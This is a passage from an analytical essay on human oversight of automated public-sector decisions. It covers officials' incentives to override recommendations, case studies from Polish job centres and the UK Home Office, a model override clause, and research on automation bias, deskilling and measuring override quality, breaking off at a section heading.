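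An override right that lacks these parts leaves what Wagner calls quasi-automation. The EDPS concludes from this that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and manage the system as if it ran alone. So an office that cannot give its officials time or evidence should plan its other safeguards as though nobody were checking the recommendations.

Fairness to the official also matters. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An office that withholds them and then disciplines the official who signed is blaming someone who could not have done otherwise. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people sense this. In its experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves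 and the crash, than participants who had one. Drone operations are very different from benefit claims, but the result gives offices some reason to doubt that requiring a signature makes officials feel responsible.

### Why unequal effort defeats a formal right

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how an official with full permission to override a decision can rationally choose not to.

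An official believes there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. Correcting an error is worth *b* to her. If she overrides a recommendation that was right, she suffers a penalty *k*, which might be a reprimand or embarrassment. Any override also requires paperwork, which is a burden of *c*. Accepting brings no penalty or paperwork, even when the recommendation is wrong, because nobody asks about acceptances.

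Her expected gain from overriding is *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *k* − *c*. Overriding is better than accepting when this gain is greater than zero, which is when *p* exceeds (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *k*).

| Situation | *b* | *k* | *c* | She overrides above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting and being mistaken matter equally, no paperwork | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a form to fill in | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
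| Less reward for correcting, a larger penalty, the same form | 5 | 20 | 4 | 0.96 |

Suppose the official opens the cleaner's payslip and sees one wage where the system counted two. The cleaner might have two jobs that pay the same, so the official puts the chance of an error at 0.9. The official's job description is the same in all three situations, but she overrides the system only in the first two. In the third, she accepts a refusal that she believes is probably wrong. If her estimate is accurate, she will wrongly refuse about nine of every ten such claims.

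Paperwork can prevent overrides altogether. If *c* is as large as *b*, the threshold reaches 1 and she never overrides, even when she is certain. This could happen in an office where the form takes half an hour and nobody hears what happened to the claimant.

The formula also gives a reason to keep some consequences. With *k* and *c* both at zero, the threshold is zero, so she would override on the slightest doubt and reverse many correct recommendations. If a wrong override and a missed error do equal harm, the office makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 0.5, so officials should care about both equally. An office could also get closer to this threshold by holding officials to account for acceptances. If she faced a penalty of 20 for accepting a wrong recommendation in the third situation, the threshold would fall from 0.96 to about 0.53. But this would make officials more fearful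 overall, and frightened officials can protect themselves in other ways, such as leaving a claim undecided.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a fuller version of this argument. Its usual example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge suffers an extra loss from a mistake made against the system's recommendation, on top of the harm the mistake does anyway. This loss plays the same role as *k*, and the model has no separate term for paperwork.

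Suppose that jailing someone harmless and releasing someone who reoffends each count as a loss of 1. A judge who faces no other loss releases anyone whose risk of reoffending is at most 50%. If a mistake made against the system's recommendation carries an extra loss of 2, the judge releases only defendants with a risk of 25% or less when the system recommends jail, but releases those with a risk of up to 75% when it recommends release. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 40% is therefore jailed only if the system recommends it. The judge's 40% already takes account of whatever the recommendation reveals about the defendant, so the difference comes entirely from fear of the extra loss for a mistaken override.

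McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why officials might feel such a loss. The first is institutional, such as audits or public backlash, and an agency can address it. The second is psychological, because people tend to feel losses more than equal gains, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss. An official might therefore hesitate even in an office that never punished anyone, so protection from penalty is unlikely to bring the threshold down to 0.5.

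McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the system so that it recommends an option less often if people are reluctant to overrule that recommendation, or returns "don't know" when it is unsure. In the benefits office, the system could then pass on a claim with conflicting wage records without recommending refusal. Withholding recommendations loses some information, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to reduce the problem but not remove it. Their paper is theoretical, so it shows how reluctance distorts decisions but cannot measure how reluctant staff are in any real agency.

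### Polish job centres

Poland's system for profiling jobseekers, compulsory in all public job centres, is an example of a government granting the permission and the control but little else. The algorithm sorted people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centres in practice offered little to people in the least favoured category, so a wrong profile could matter a great deal.

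The software let advisers accept or refuse the computed profile, and they had grounds to disagree with it. For instance, a question about the main obstacle to finding work allowed only 22 answers, and an adviser who talks to a jobseeker may learn of an obstacle that fits none of them.

The other parts were weak or missing. The EDPS reports excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and results presented in a way that made them hard to assess. Where local managers banned overrides, advisers could not use the permission granted in Warsaw. These managers feared scrutiny themselves, so the penalty in the model started higher up and reached the adviser through them. A clause protecting only officials would have left the managers with the same fear.

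The government's aims also conflicted. AlgorithmWatch explains that the profile was meant to be advisory, but the labour ministry wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way, and each override makes them less standard. The ministry had a reason for wanting this. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how the system that profiling replaced had drawn criticism for leaving too much to advisers' discretion and for giving more skilled jobseekers preferential access to help. An unrestricted override right might have brought that favouritism back. Written guidance on legitimate grounds for an override, which advisers lacked, would have addressed both concerns better than an informal ban.

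Research on oversight has focused on the limits of human attention and judgment. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues from a study of the Polish system that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affect what frontline staff can do. This seems right, at least for the local bans on overrides. An adviser whose manager has forbidden overrides may already know that the profile is wrong, and a course on automation bias would not help.

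### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Officials using IPIC, the rule-based tool that recommends which immigration cases to act on, reportedly have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, argues that officials under "punishing targets and casework backlogs" may rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting one is so much easier than looking at it critically and rejecting it.

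The Home Office disputes that officials go along with the tool. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The ICO read the material the department had withheld and accepted this account of how IPIC works. But it was deciding whether the department could keep that material secret, so it had no need to observe officials or count their decisions.

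Both sides could be right about targets. A department can set no target for accepting the AI's recommendations and still expect staff to clear a certain number of cases, a quota that would favour whichever choice is quicker.

It is unclear whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation in IPIC takes less effort. After accepting one, the official still has to enter the action in the main casework system. If this takes longer than typing a reason for rejecting it, accepting could be more work overall. But a tired official could accept now and leave the second step for later. Someone would have to time both routes from the first screen to the end of the case, then compare the extra effort with what officials think will happen to them if they reject a recommendation wrongly.

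The second step gives affected people some protection, because an official who accepts too quickly has another chance to notice the mistake before it has any effect. The benefits office could add the same step for refusals, as long as officials had to look at evidence rather than just click again.

Privacy International also found that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one, which it presents as another advantage of accepting. But the longer period could make rejecting safer if the official who made the decision can change it herself, because she has more time to correct a mistaken rejection. If a manager can change it, the override can still be reversed after an acceptance would have become final. An agency should therefore specify who can reverse an override, for how long, and whether the official who made it finds out.

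### Should officials have to give reasons?

There is a fairly strong case for requiring officials to give reasons when they override a recommendation. Without reasons, the benefits office would know that officials overrode 60 recommendations last week but not that a dozen of those involved doubled wages, so nobody would repair the fault. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for officials to override out of prejudice. The office is entitled to ask about overrides because 20 of the 60 were mistakes, and each mistake harmed a claimant or cost public money.

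Sterz and colleagues say accountability can both help and hinder oversight. People who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention, but those who must file a report after an override, and doubt that they could justify it well, may let the system's output stand. This would discourage some overrides more than others. A caseworker can easily write "The payslip shows one wage", but a sense that a claimant didn't understand the question is harder to record on a form, and it may be the kind of knowledge the office kept a human for.

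None of these arguments supports requiring officials to give reasons only when they override the system. An official who accepts the system's wrong refusal also makes a decision that harms someone, and the office learns just as much from finding out what she looked at.

If overriding the AI and following it require the same paperwork, the paperwork no longer affects the official's choice. The threshold for overriding in the third situation falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so the official who is 90% sure about the cleaner's payslip now overrides. The threshold is still well above 0.5 because a mistaken override carries the larger penalty, so officials still need protection.

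However, requiring a note when officials accept a recommendation, as well as when they override it, would take much more time. If they override the recommendation on 60 of 1,000 claims a week, two-minute notes on those take two hours, and notes on the other 940 would take another 31. Officials who write hundreds of notes a week would soon paste in "agree with recommendation", and managers would learn nothing from those notes.

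The office could keep the two choices equal with less work. It could ask every official to select the document that settled the claim, which takes a few seconds and is hard to do honestly without opening a document. It could then ask for a fuller explanation of 50 decisions a week, picked at random from both overrides and acceptances. At ten minutes each, the explanations would take a little over eight hours a week in total.

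Another possibility is to require officials to give a reason whenever they refuse a claim, whatever the system recommended. Accepting a wrong recommendation to refuse would then take more effort than overriding it, which would help the cleaner. The rule would also make officials more likely to pay, and an agency worried about fraud might reasonably object. This bias towards paying seems justified where a wrong refusal leaves someone without money for food and the office can recover a wrong payment later.

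### Who should hold the right

The official who decides the claim is the obvious person to hold the override right, because she has the file open and can act before the decision letter goes out. But she has to clear claims quickly and also check the system, and these two jobs can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must hire the best candidates and also watch the hiring system for unfairness, and who can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable.

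A separate reviewer would avoid this conflict but would add delay and make it less clear whose job it is to act. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. It seems better to give one named official per claim the right to override and let a second person review the decision afterwards.

Stopping the system needs a different arrangement. An official who has seen three doubled wages in a morning has found an urgent problem, but she cannot know how many other claims are affected or how a stop would affect waiting times. The EDPS would let her pause the whole system if she suspects a systemic fault. In the benefits office, a narrower power would do less damage. She could stop all recommendations based on the wage calculation for a day while managers investigate and the rest of the system keeps running.

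*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes extending such powers to residents. The proposal covers automated control of power grids, heating and traffic signals, and has three levels. An engineer on duty can stop the system for up to four hours if there is immediate risk. A municipal controller can pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross an agreed threshold. A standing civic board with community members can impose a hold of up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm. At each level, the system reverts to a fallback that the city has already tested.

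Mushkani tried this in simulations. In a power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs initially lost 5.61 times as much electricity, relative to demand, as other customers. After an override, the ratio fell to 0.69. The total shortage stayed the same, so the other customers' losses more than doubled, from about 27 to 62 megawatt-hours. In the traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds and vehicles lost 6 seconds on average.

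These results mostly show that the fallbacks were fairer than the original controls, as Mushkani designed them to be. The data were synthetic, and an automatic rule triggered the overrides in the power simulation. It is still unknown whether a real board would step in at the right moment.

Residents could not take over individual benefit decisions in any case, because a board would have to read the cleaner's private records, and claimants with popular causes might do better than others. But a board could use figures on errors and complaints to decide whether the system should keep running, and its members would not depend on the office for promotion. Pausing the system would be difficult because the office would need enough staff to decide 1,000 claims a week by hand, whereas a traffic signal can return to a fixed timetable. Without those staff, a 30-day hold would delay payments to the people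 it was meant to protect.

The cleaner should not decide her own claim, but she knows better than anyone how many jobs she has. Her most useful power at this stage is to send evidence that an official has to open. This is separate from her right to appeal.

### A model clause for the benefits office

The wording below is illustrative, as are its periods and proportions. An office would need to adapt it to its own law and staffing.

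1. **Permission.** The official assigned to a claim decides it, and may accept, change or reject the system's recommendation. No manager may forbid overrides, limit their number or set a target for them. The office publishes guidance on proper grounds for an override, and an official may rely on a ground that the guidance does not list.

2. **Control.** The screen offers "accept" and "decide differently" side by side, and both take the same number of steps. If the control fails, the official records the decision in writing and the office carries it out.

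3. **Evidence.** The official can open every record behind the recommendation and everything the claimant has sent. If a record that matters is missing or contradicts another, the official sets the recommendation aside and decides the claim from the evidence.

4. **Time.** The office bases daily workloads on the measured time for a full check. An official may keep a claim open for two further working days to make inquiries, and the office does not count this against her.

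5. **Reasons.** For every decision, the official selects the document or fact that settled it. Every refusal also needs a written reason, whatever the system recommended. Each week the office asks for a fuller explanation of one decision in 20, chosen at random from acceptances and overrides alike.

6. **Protection.** The office treats a mistaken override and a mistaken acceptance in the same way. It does not penalise an official for either if she looked at the evidence and decided honestly. This protection does not cover discrimination, dishonesty or a decision made without opening the file. It applies equally to managers whose teams override often.

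7. **Effect.** An override takes effect in the payment and letter systems before either sends anything out. No automatic process may reverse it. A person who reverses it must give a name and a reason, and must inform both the official and the claimant.

8. **Stopping the line.** An official who finds the same apparent fault in two or more claims may stop all recommendations of that type for one working day. Clause 6 protects her if she turns out to be wrong. Before the day ends, the head of the office extends or lifts the stop and gives all officials a written reason. During a stop, officials decide the affected claims by hand, and the office makes provisional payments to claimants who would otherwise be paid late.

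9. **The claimant's evidence.** A claimant may send evidence at any time before the decision, and the official must open it before refusing the claim. This clause does not limit the claimant's right to appeal.

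## Over-reliance and justified agreement

Suppose the cleaner never uploaded her payslip, and her employer's two reports carried different reference numbers, so they looked like reports of wages from two jobs. The system recommends refusing her claim. An official, Ruth, opens the wage records and the application form, finds nothing that contradicts the recommendation and accepts it. Suppose instead the claim goes to Ruth's colleague Daniel, who reads "refuse: income above limit" and accepts the recommendation without opening anything.

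Both decisions are wrong, and an auditor who looked only at outcomes would see no difference. But neither official over-relied on the system, because the file contained no sign of the mistake. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation that the official could have recognised as wrong. If the payslip had been in the file, Ruth would have seen a single wage and overridden the refusal, while Daniel would have over-relied by accepting it anyway.

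Over-reliance therefore depends on the evidence in a particular case. Daniel's habit is a form of automation bias, which includes failing to look for other evidence as well as discounting it. He has the habit in both versions of the story, but looking for other evidence would have helped the cleaner in only one of them.

### Why agreement is often the right choice

An official in the benefits office working alone would get 150 of 1,000 claims wrong, while the system gets 100 wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they would disagree on 220 claims, and the system would be right on 135 of those (61%). She should therefore side with the system when they disagree if she has only her general judgment to go on.

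Now suppose she opens the documents that settle each claim, and gets only 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. She and the system disagree on 116 claims, and she is right on 98 of them (84%), so she should now usually override the system when they disagree.

This calculation assumes that the official and the system make unrelated mistakes, which is often false. Ruth read the same duplicated wage records as the system, so she was likely to repeat its error. A check is more useful when the official uses a source that the system did not.

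Daniel's habit leaves the office with 100 errors per 1,000 claims, fewer than the 150 that careful officials would make without the system, so it is hard to call his agreement irrational. But he contributes nothing, even though the office pays him to catch errors and the cleaner may believe that somebody considered her claim.

### Related terms

The usual starting point for research on automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. In that study, people who monitored a simulated cockpit with an automated aid missed events that the aid didn't point out, and followed wrong prompts that other instruments contradicted. Researchers still distinguish these two kinds of error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the missed events errors of omission and the wrong actions errors of commission.

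| Term | Meaning | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Acting on a wrong output | Daniel accepts the refusal although the payslip is in the file |
| Error of omission | Failing to act because the system gave no prompt | An official leaves a message from a claimant in danger unread because the system did not mark it urgent |
| Complacency | Monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable | After a month without a visible mistake, an official stops opening wage records |
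| Anchoring | Starting from the system's answer and moving too little away from it | The system gives an income of £1,900. The payslip shows £950, but the official settles on £1,700 |
| Selective adherence | Following advice mainly when it fits a prior view | An official accepts refusals for claimants he already suspects, and checks the others |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting a right recommendation | An official overrides a correct refusal because she distrusts the software |

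Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, describes them as similar. But the differences affect what an agency should do. A rule that officials must open the payslip would help with Daniel but do little for an official who opens it and still anchors on the system's figure.

Under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

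*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to take advice from algorithms, as opposing tendencies. They are opposed in a single decision, but a group of officials can over-rely and under-rely in the same week. The officials in the benefits office accepted 60 wrong recommendations and rejected 20 right ones. Telling them to trust the system less might lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones.

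### How often wrong advice spoils a right answer

To identify over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have decided without the system. Medicine offers some of the best evidence, because doctors can often establish the right answer later. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order.

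AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 AI-assisted readings. Wang and colleagues attributed 132 of these errors (45.5%) to automation bias because, in each case, the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it.

It would be easy to misread 45.5% as the chance that AI misleads a clinician. That happened in only 1.7% of readings. The percentage is high partly because AI had removed so many other errors. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, which ended as follows:

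| Clinician without AI | Clinician with wrong AI diagnosis | Share of all 8,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

The clinicians therefore caught about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses. When the AI was wrong on cases they had got right without it, they answered wrongly about a quarter of the time.

Even this may overstate the effect. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to a right one when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, so the AI is unlikely to have prompted the correction. People don't always read a difficult scan the same way twice, and some of the 132 errors were probably due to this ordinary inconsistency.

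The least specialised clinicians were misled most often, but they also gained the most. AI corrected about 36 mistakes for each clinician outside sports medicine and introduced between four and five new ones. For each sports medicine expert, it corrected about four and introduced between one and two. An agency that worried only about over-reliance might take the system away from the staff who benefit most from it.

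Wang and colleagues had shown the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and warned them about low-confidence results. The clinicians still made more mistakes on those scans, and in one range of uncertain AI results they did worse with AI than without it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues more generally that a better average can hide rare but severe failures. The 20 clinicians who were interviewed all denied that AI had misled them, so a staff survey is a poor way to look for over-reliance.

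Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to the "don't know" option in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. When they withheld the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans in a simulation, misleading events fell from 132 to 77, but total errors fell only from 290 to 265. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues later reported in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

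Kahn and colleagues studied a setting further from government offices, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

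In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18.2% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 8.3% for cadets. The cadets may have been better at resisting bad advice, but they had also identified more aircraft correctly in practice rounds (77% against the public's 52%) and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' training made the difference.

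They also report a doubtful figure for "algorithm aversion", about 45% of rounds in both groups, which would suggest massive under-reliance. They counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI's advice matched. Counting this justified agreement as aversion makes people look much more stubborn than they were.

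A better system can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so experience did not protect people here as it seemed to with the knee scans.

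This does not mean that a benefits office should buy a worse system. At present, the system makes 100 errors per 1,000 claims, officials catch 40% of them, and 60 get through. If a better system made 20 errors per 1,000 claims, only 20 would get through even if officials stopped checking completely. But Dell'Acqua's result is a warning that the office cannot assume a better system will produce better decisions, and has to measure how well officials and the system perform together.

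### Advice that fits what people already think

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The study involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describe how it worked:

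1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to do sums against the clock and to play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return.
2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, to hire or lend to. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.
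4. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI. They did not follow either much, so the equal rates are not evidence of blind obedience. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Commission's own team wrote in a post, *Fair decision making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024), that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

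The AI's weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. An official can therefore reject many recommendations and still pass on a system's bias, because small effects in the same direction add up.

It is also unclear which choices were mistakes. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, so by that standard they relied on the AI too little. But following the generic AI would also have meant discriminating. An agency has to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation before it can measure over-reliance, and accuracy alone may not be the right test.

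Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. Their results allow a simpler explanation than selective adherence, because the professionals' preferences had the same influence on their choices with or without an AI. Someone who prefers German applicants will often choose the one that a pro-German AI recommends, and might have done so anyway. Showing selective adherence requires evidence that people give the advice itself more weight when it fits their views.

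In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on such biases in the organisations where officials work. Their own experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, come closer to isolating selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought a human expert had.

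Among 605 participants, those who saw an algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who saw a human expert's. A second experiment with 904 people had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

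Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm with discriminatory results, had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, or may have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

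Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias, whereas Wang and colleagues found it in nearly half of the remaining errors. These results are compatible because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert, while Wang and colleagues asked whether people get more cases wrong after seeing a wrong output. People might defer to both, and the cleaner would lose her money whether the wrong advice came from a machine or an expert. Spatola found that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did, which also suggests that people don't defer only to machines.

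### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments used a rate of errors, a file and a set of consequences that no benefits office has.

About half the advice in Kahn and colleagues' experiment was wrong, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than an official whose system is right 90% of the time. Participants also had everything they needed on one screen, whereas an official may have to find a payslip in another program, ring an employer or judge whether a claimant misunderstood a form. The experiment didn't include these tasks, so it cannot show how often officials skip them.

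The participants had little at stake. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre study received an average of about €4 to €6, and no applicant lost a home because of their choices. Real consequences might make officials more careful, but managers, targets and the fear of a mistaken override could also make them accept more recommendations. An agency cannot learn from an experiment which effect is larger in its own office.

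Some professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues in interviews that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Few experiments vary the employer's priorities, guidance or feedback, although an agency could change all three.

Another gap is errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not measure because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. In government, these errors include failing to flag a fraudulent claim or mark a message as urgent.

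Experiments are still useful because the researchers know the right answer and can compare the same task with and without AI. Evidence from deployed government systems comes from real decisions, but it is often unclear which of them were right.

### Whether long use weakens vigilance and skill

An official who checks the AI's output carefully in the first week may not do so after a year. She might lose vigilance and stop looking for errors she could still recognise, or lose skill and fail to recognise an error even when she looks at it.

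Staying vigilant becomes harder as the system improves. Each day, an official who decides 30 claims will see about three wrong recommendations if the system is right 90% of the time. At 99%, she will see fewer than two in a five-day week. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

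Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. They are mainly concerned with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps with little direction. People who supervise agents have to approve one action after another, and some stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper adds that people find it hard to switch from quick, routine judgment to careful analysis in the middle of a task. An official who has just accepted 20 correct recommendations in a row could therefore find it hard to examine the next one carefully.

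Their paper is an argument based on earlier research, with no new experiment. It gives good reasons to expect a decline but doesn't establish how large or fast that decline would be. A caseworker who accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time has an easier job than someone supervising an agent, so the evidence on agents may overstate the risk in most current government systems.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train AI on people's responses to it. If the benefits office retrained its system on officials' decisions, the 60 wrong recommendations they accept each week would count as correct in the training data. The system would learn to repeat those errors, and officials would have even less reason to question them.

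Spatola found a similar decline, in which people who relied on direct answers later missed even obvious errors. Because they were still receiving guidance at the time, the finding does not show whether they had lost the ability to do the task or had just stopped checking.

The most direct evidence on unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

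A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and the link with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign AI at random. Once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from earlier patients, perhaps because doctors use AI for those they consider at higher risk. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way, so the result is an early warning of an effect that is not yet established.

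AI could also improve doctors' unaided performance if they learn from the growths it points out. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed a prospective trial to look for both learning and deskilling in doctors with different levels of experience. A prospective trial suits this question better than a comparison of old records because researchers can decide in advance whom to follow and what to measure.

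Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and kept waiting after it was switched off. If so, regular sessions without AI might soon restore their attention. Such sessions would help less with the newcomers Bainbridge worried about, who never learned to do the work unaided.

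## Whether officials override in the right cases

An official who never overrides the system adds nothing to its decisions, but one who overrides it often may make them worse. Whether her overrides help depends on the share of wrong recommendations she overrides (*H*), the share of right ones she overrides (*F*) and how often the system is wrong.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. If there are only two possible outcomes, such as "pay" and "refuse", overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision and overriding a right one always gives a mistake. Out of all recommendations, officials correct a share *e* × *H* and spoil a share (1 − *e*) × *F*. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

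*e* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *F*

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right.

As the system improves, it becomes harder for officials to correct more decisions than they spoil. They must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one when 10% of recommendations are wrong, and more than 99 times as likely when 1% are. The officials in the benefits office override 40 of 100 wrong recommendations and 20 of 900 right ones, which makes them 18 times as likely to override a wrong one, so their overrides help. But if a better system halved its errors to 50 per 1,000 and officials overrode wrong and right recommendations at the same rates as before, they would correct 20 decisions and spoil 21. The office would then do slightly better without their overrides.

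The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible outcomes. An official may rightly reject a payment of £400 but replace it with £350 when the correct amount is £300, so the decision is still wrong.

### Three offices with the same system

Three imaginary offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50 | 5 | 50 |
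| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| False override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left | 50 | 140 | 95 |

Officials in Office A override 50 recommendations, all of them wrong. Officials in Office B also override 50 but pick them at random, so only about one in ten of the recommendations they override is wrong. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart, although Office B ends up with nearly three times as many errors.

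Office C catches as many errors as Office A, but its officials also overturn 5% of the 900 right recommendations, which adds 45 errors. After 95 overrides, the office has five fewer errors than if its officials had accepted every recommendation.

These totals count all errors equally, however serious they are. If the 50 errors that Office C's officials corrected were wrong refusals, and the 45 they introduced were small overpayments that the office can recover, the officials did much more good than the totals suggest.

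### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates two reasons for a low catch rate. Officials may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may have doubts but not act on them.

The theory supposes that each file leaves the official with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations tend to cause more doubt than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The official overrides whenever her doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the groups is called d′ ("d-prime"):

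d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For Office C, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 1.64. For Office B, *H* and *F* are equal and d′ is zero, so its officials cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Office A has no finite d′ because its officials never overrode a right recommendation. A real office with this result would probably find a few mistaken overrides if it looked at more cases.

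Suppose the officials in Office C keep the same ability but become more or less willing to override:

| Willingness to override | False override rate | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 1% | 25% | 84 |
| As now | 5% | 50% | 95 |
| Bolder | 10% | 64% | 126 |

A manager who told these officials to challenge the system more would raise the catch rate but also increase the number of errors. Overriding more cautiously works better, but only up to a point, because 84 errors is close to the fewest they can reach with a d′ of 1.64. To do much better, they would need something that helps them recognise errors, such as the cleaner's payslip. Penalties and paperwork mainly change the threshold for overriding, while evidence and skill change d′, so an office with a poor catch rate needs to know whether the problem is its threshold or its d′.

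The calculation assumes that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width. It also gives each office a single d′, although officials might be very good at spotting doubled wages and very bad at spotting mistakes about housing costs.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

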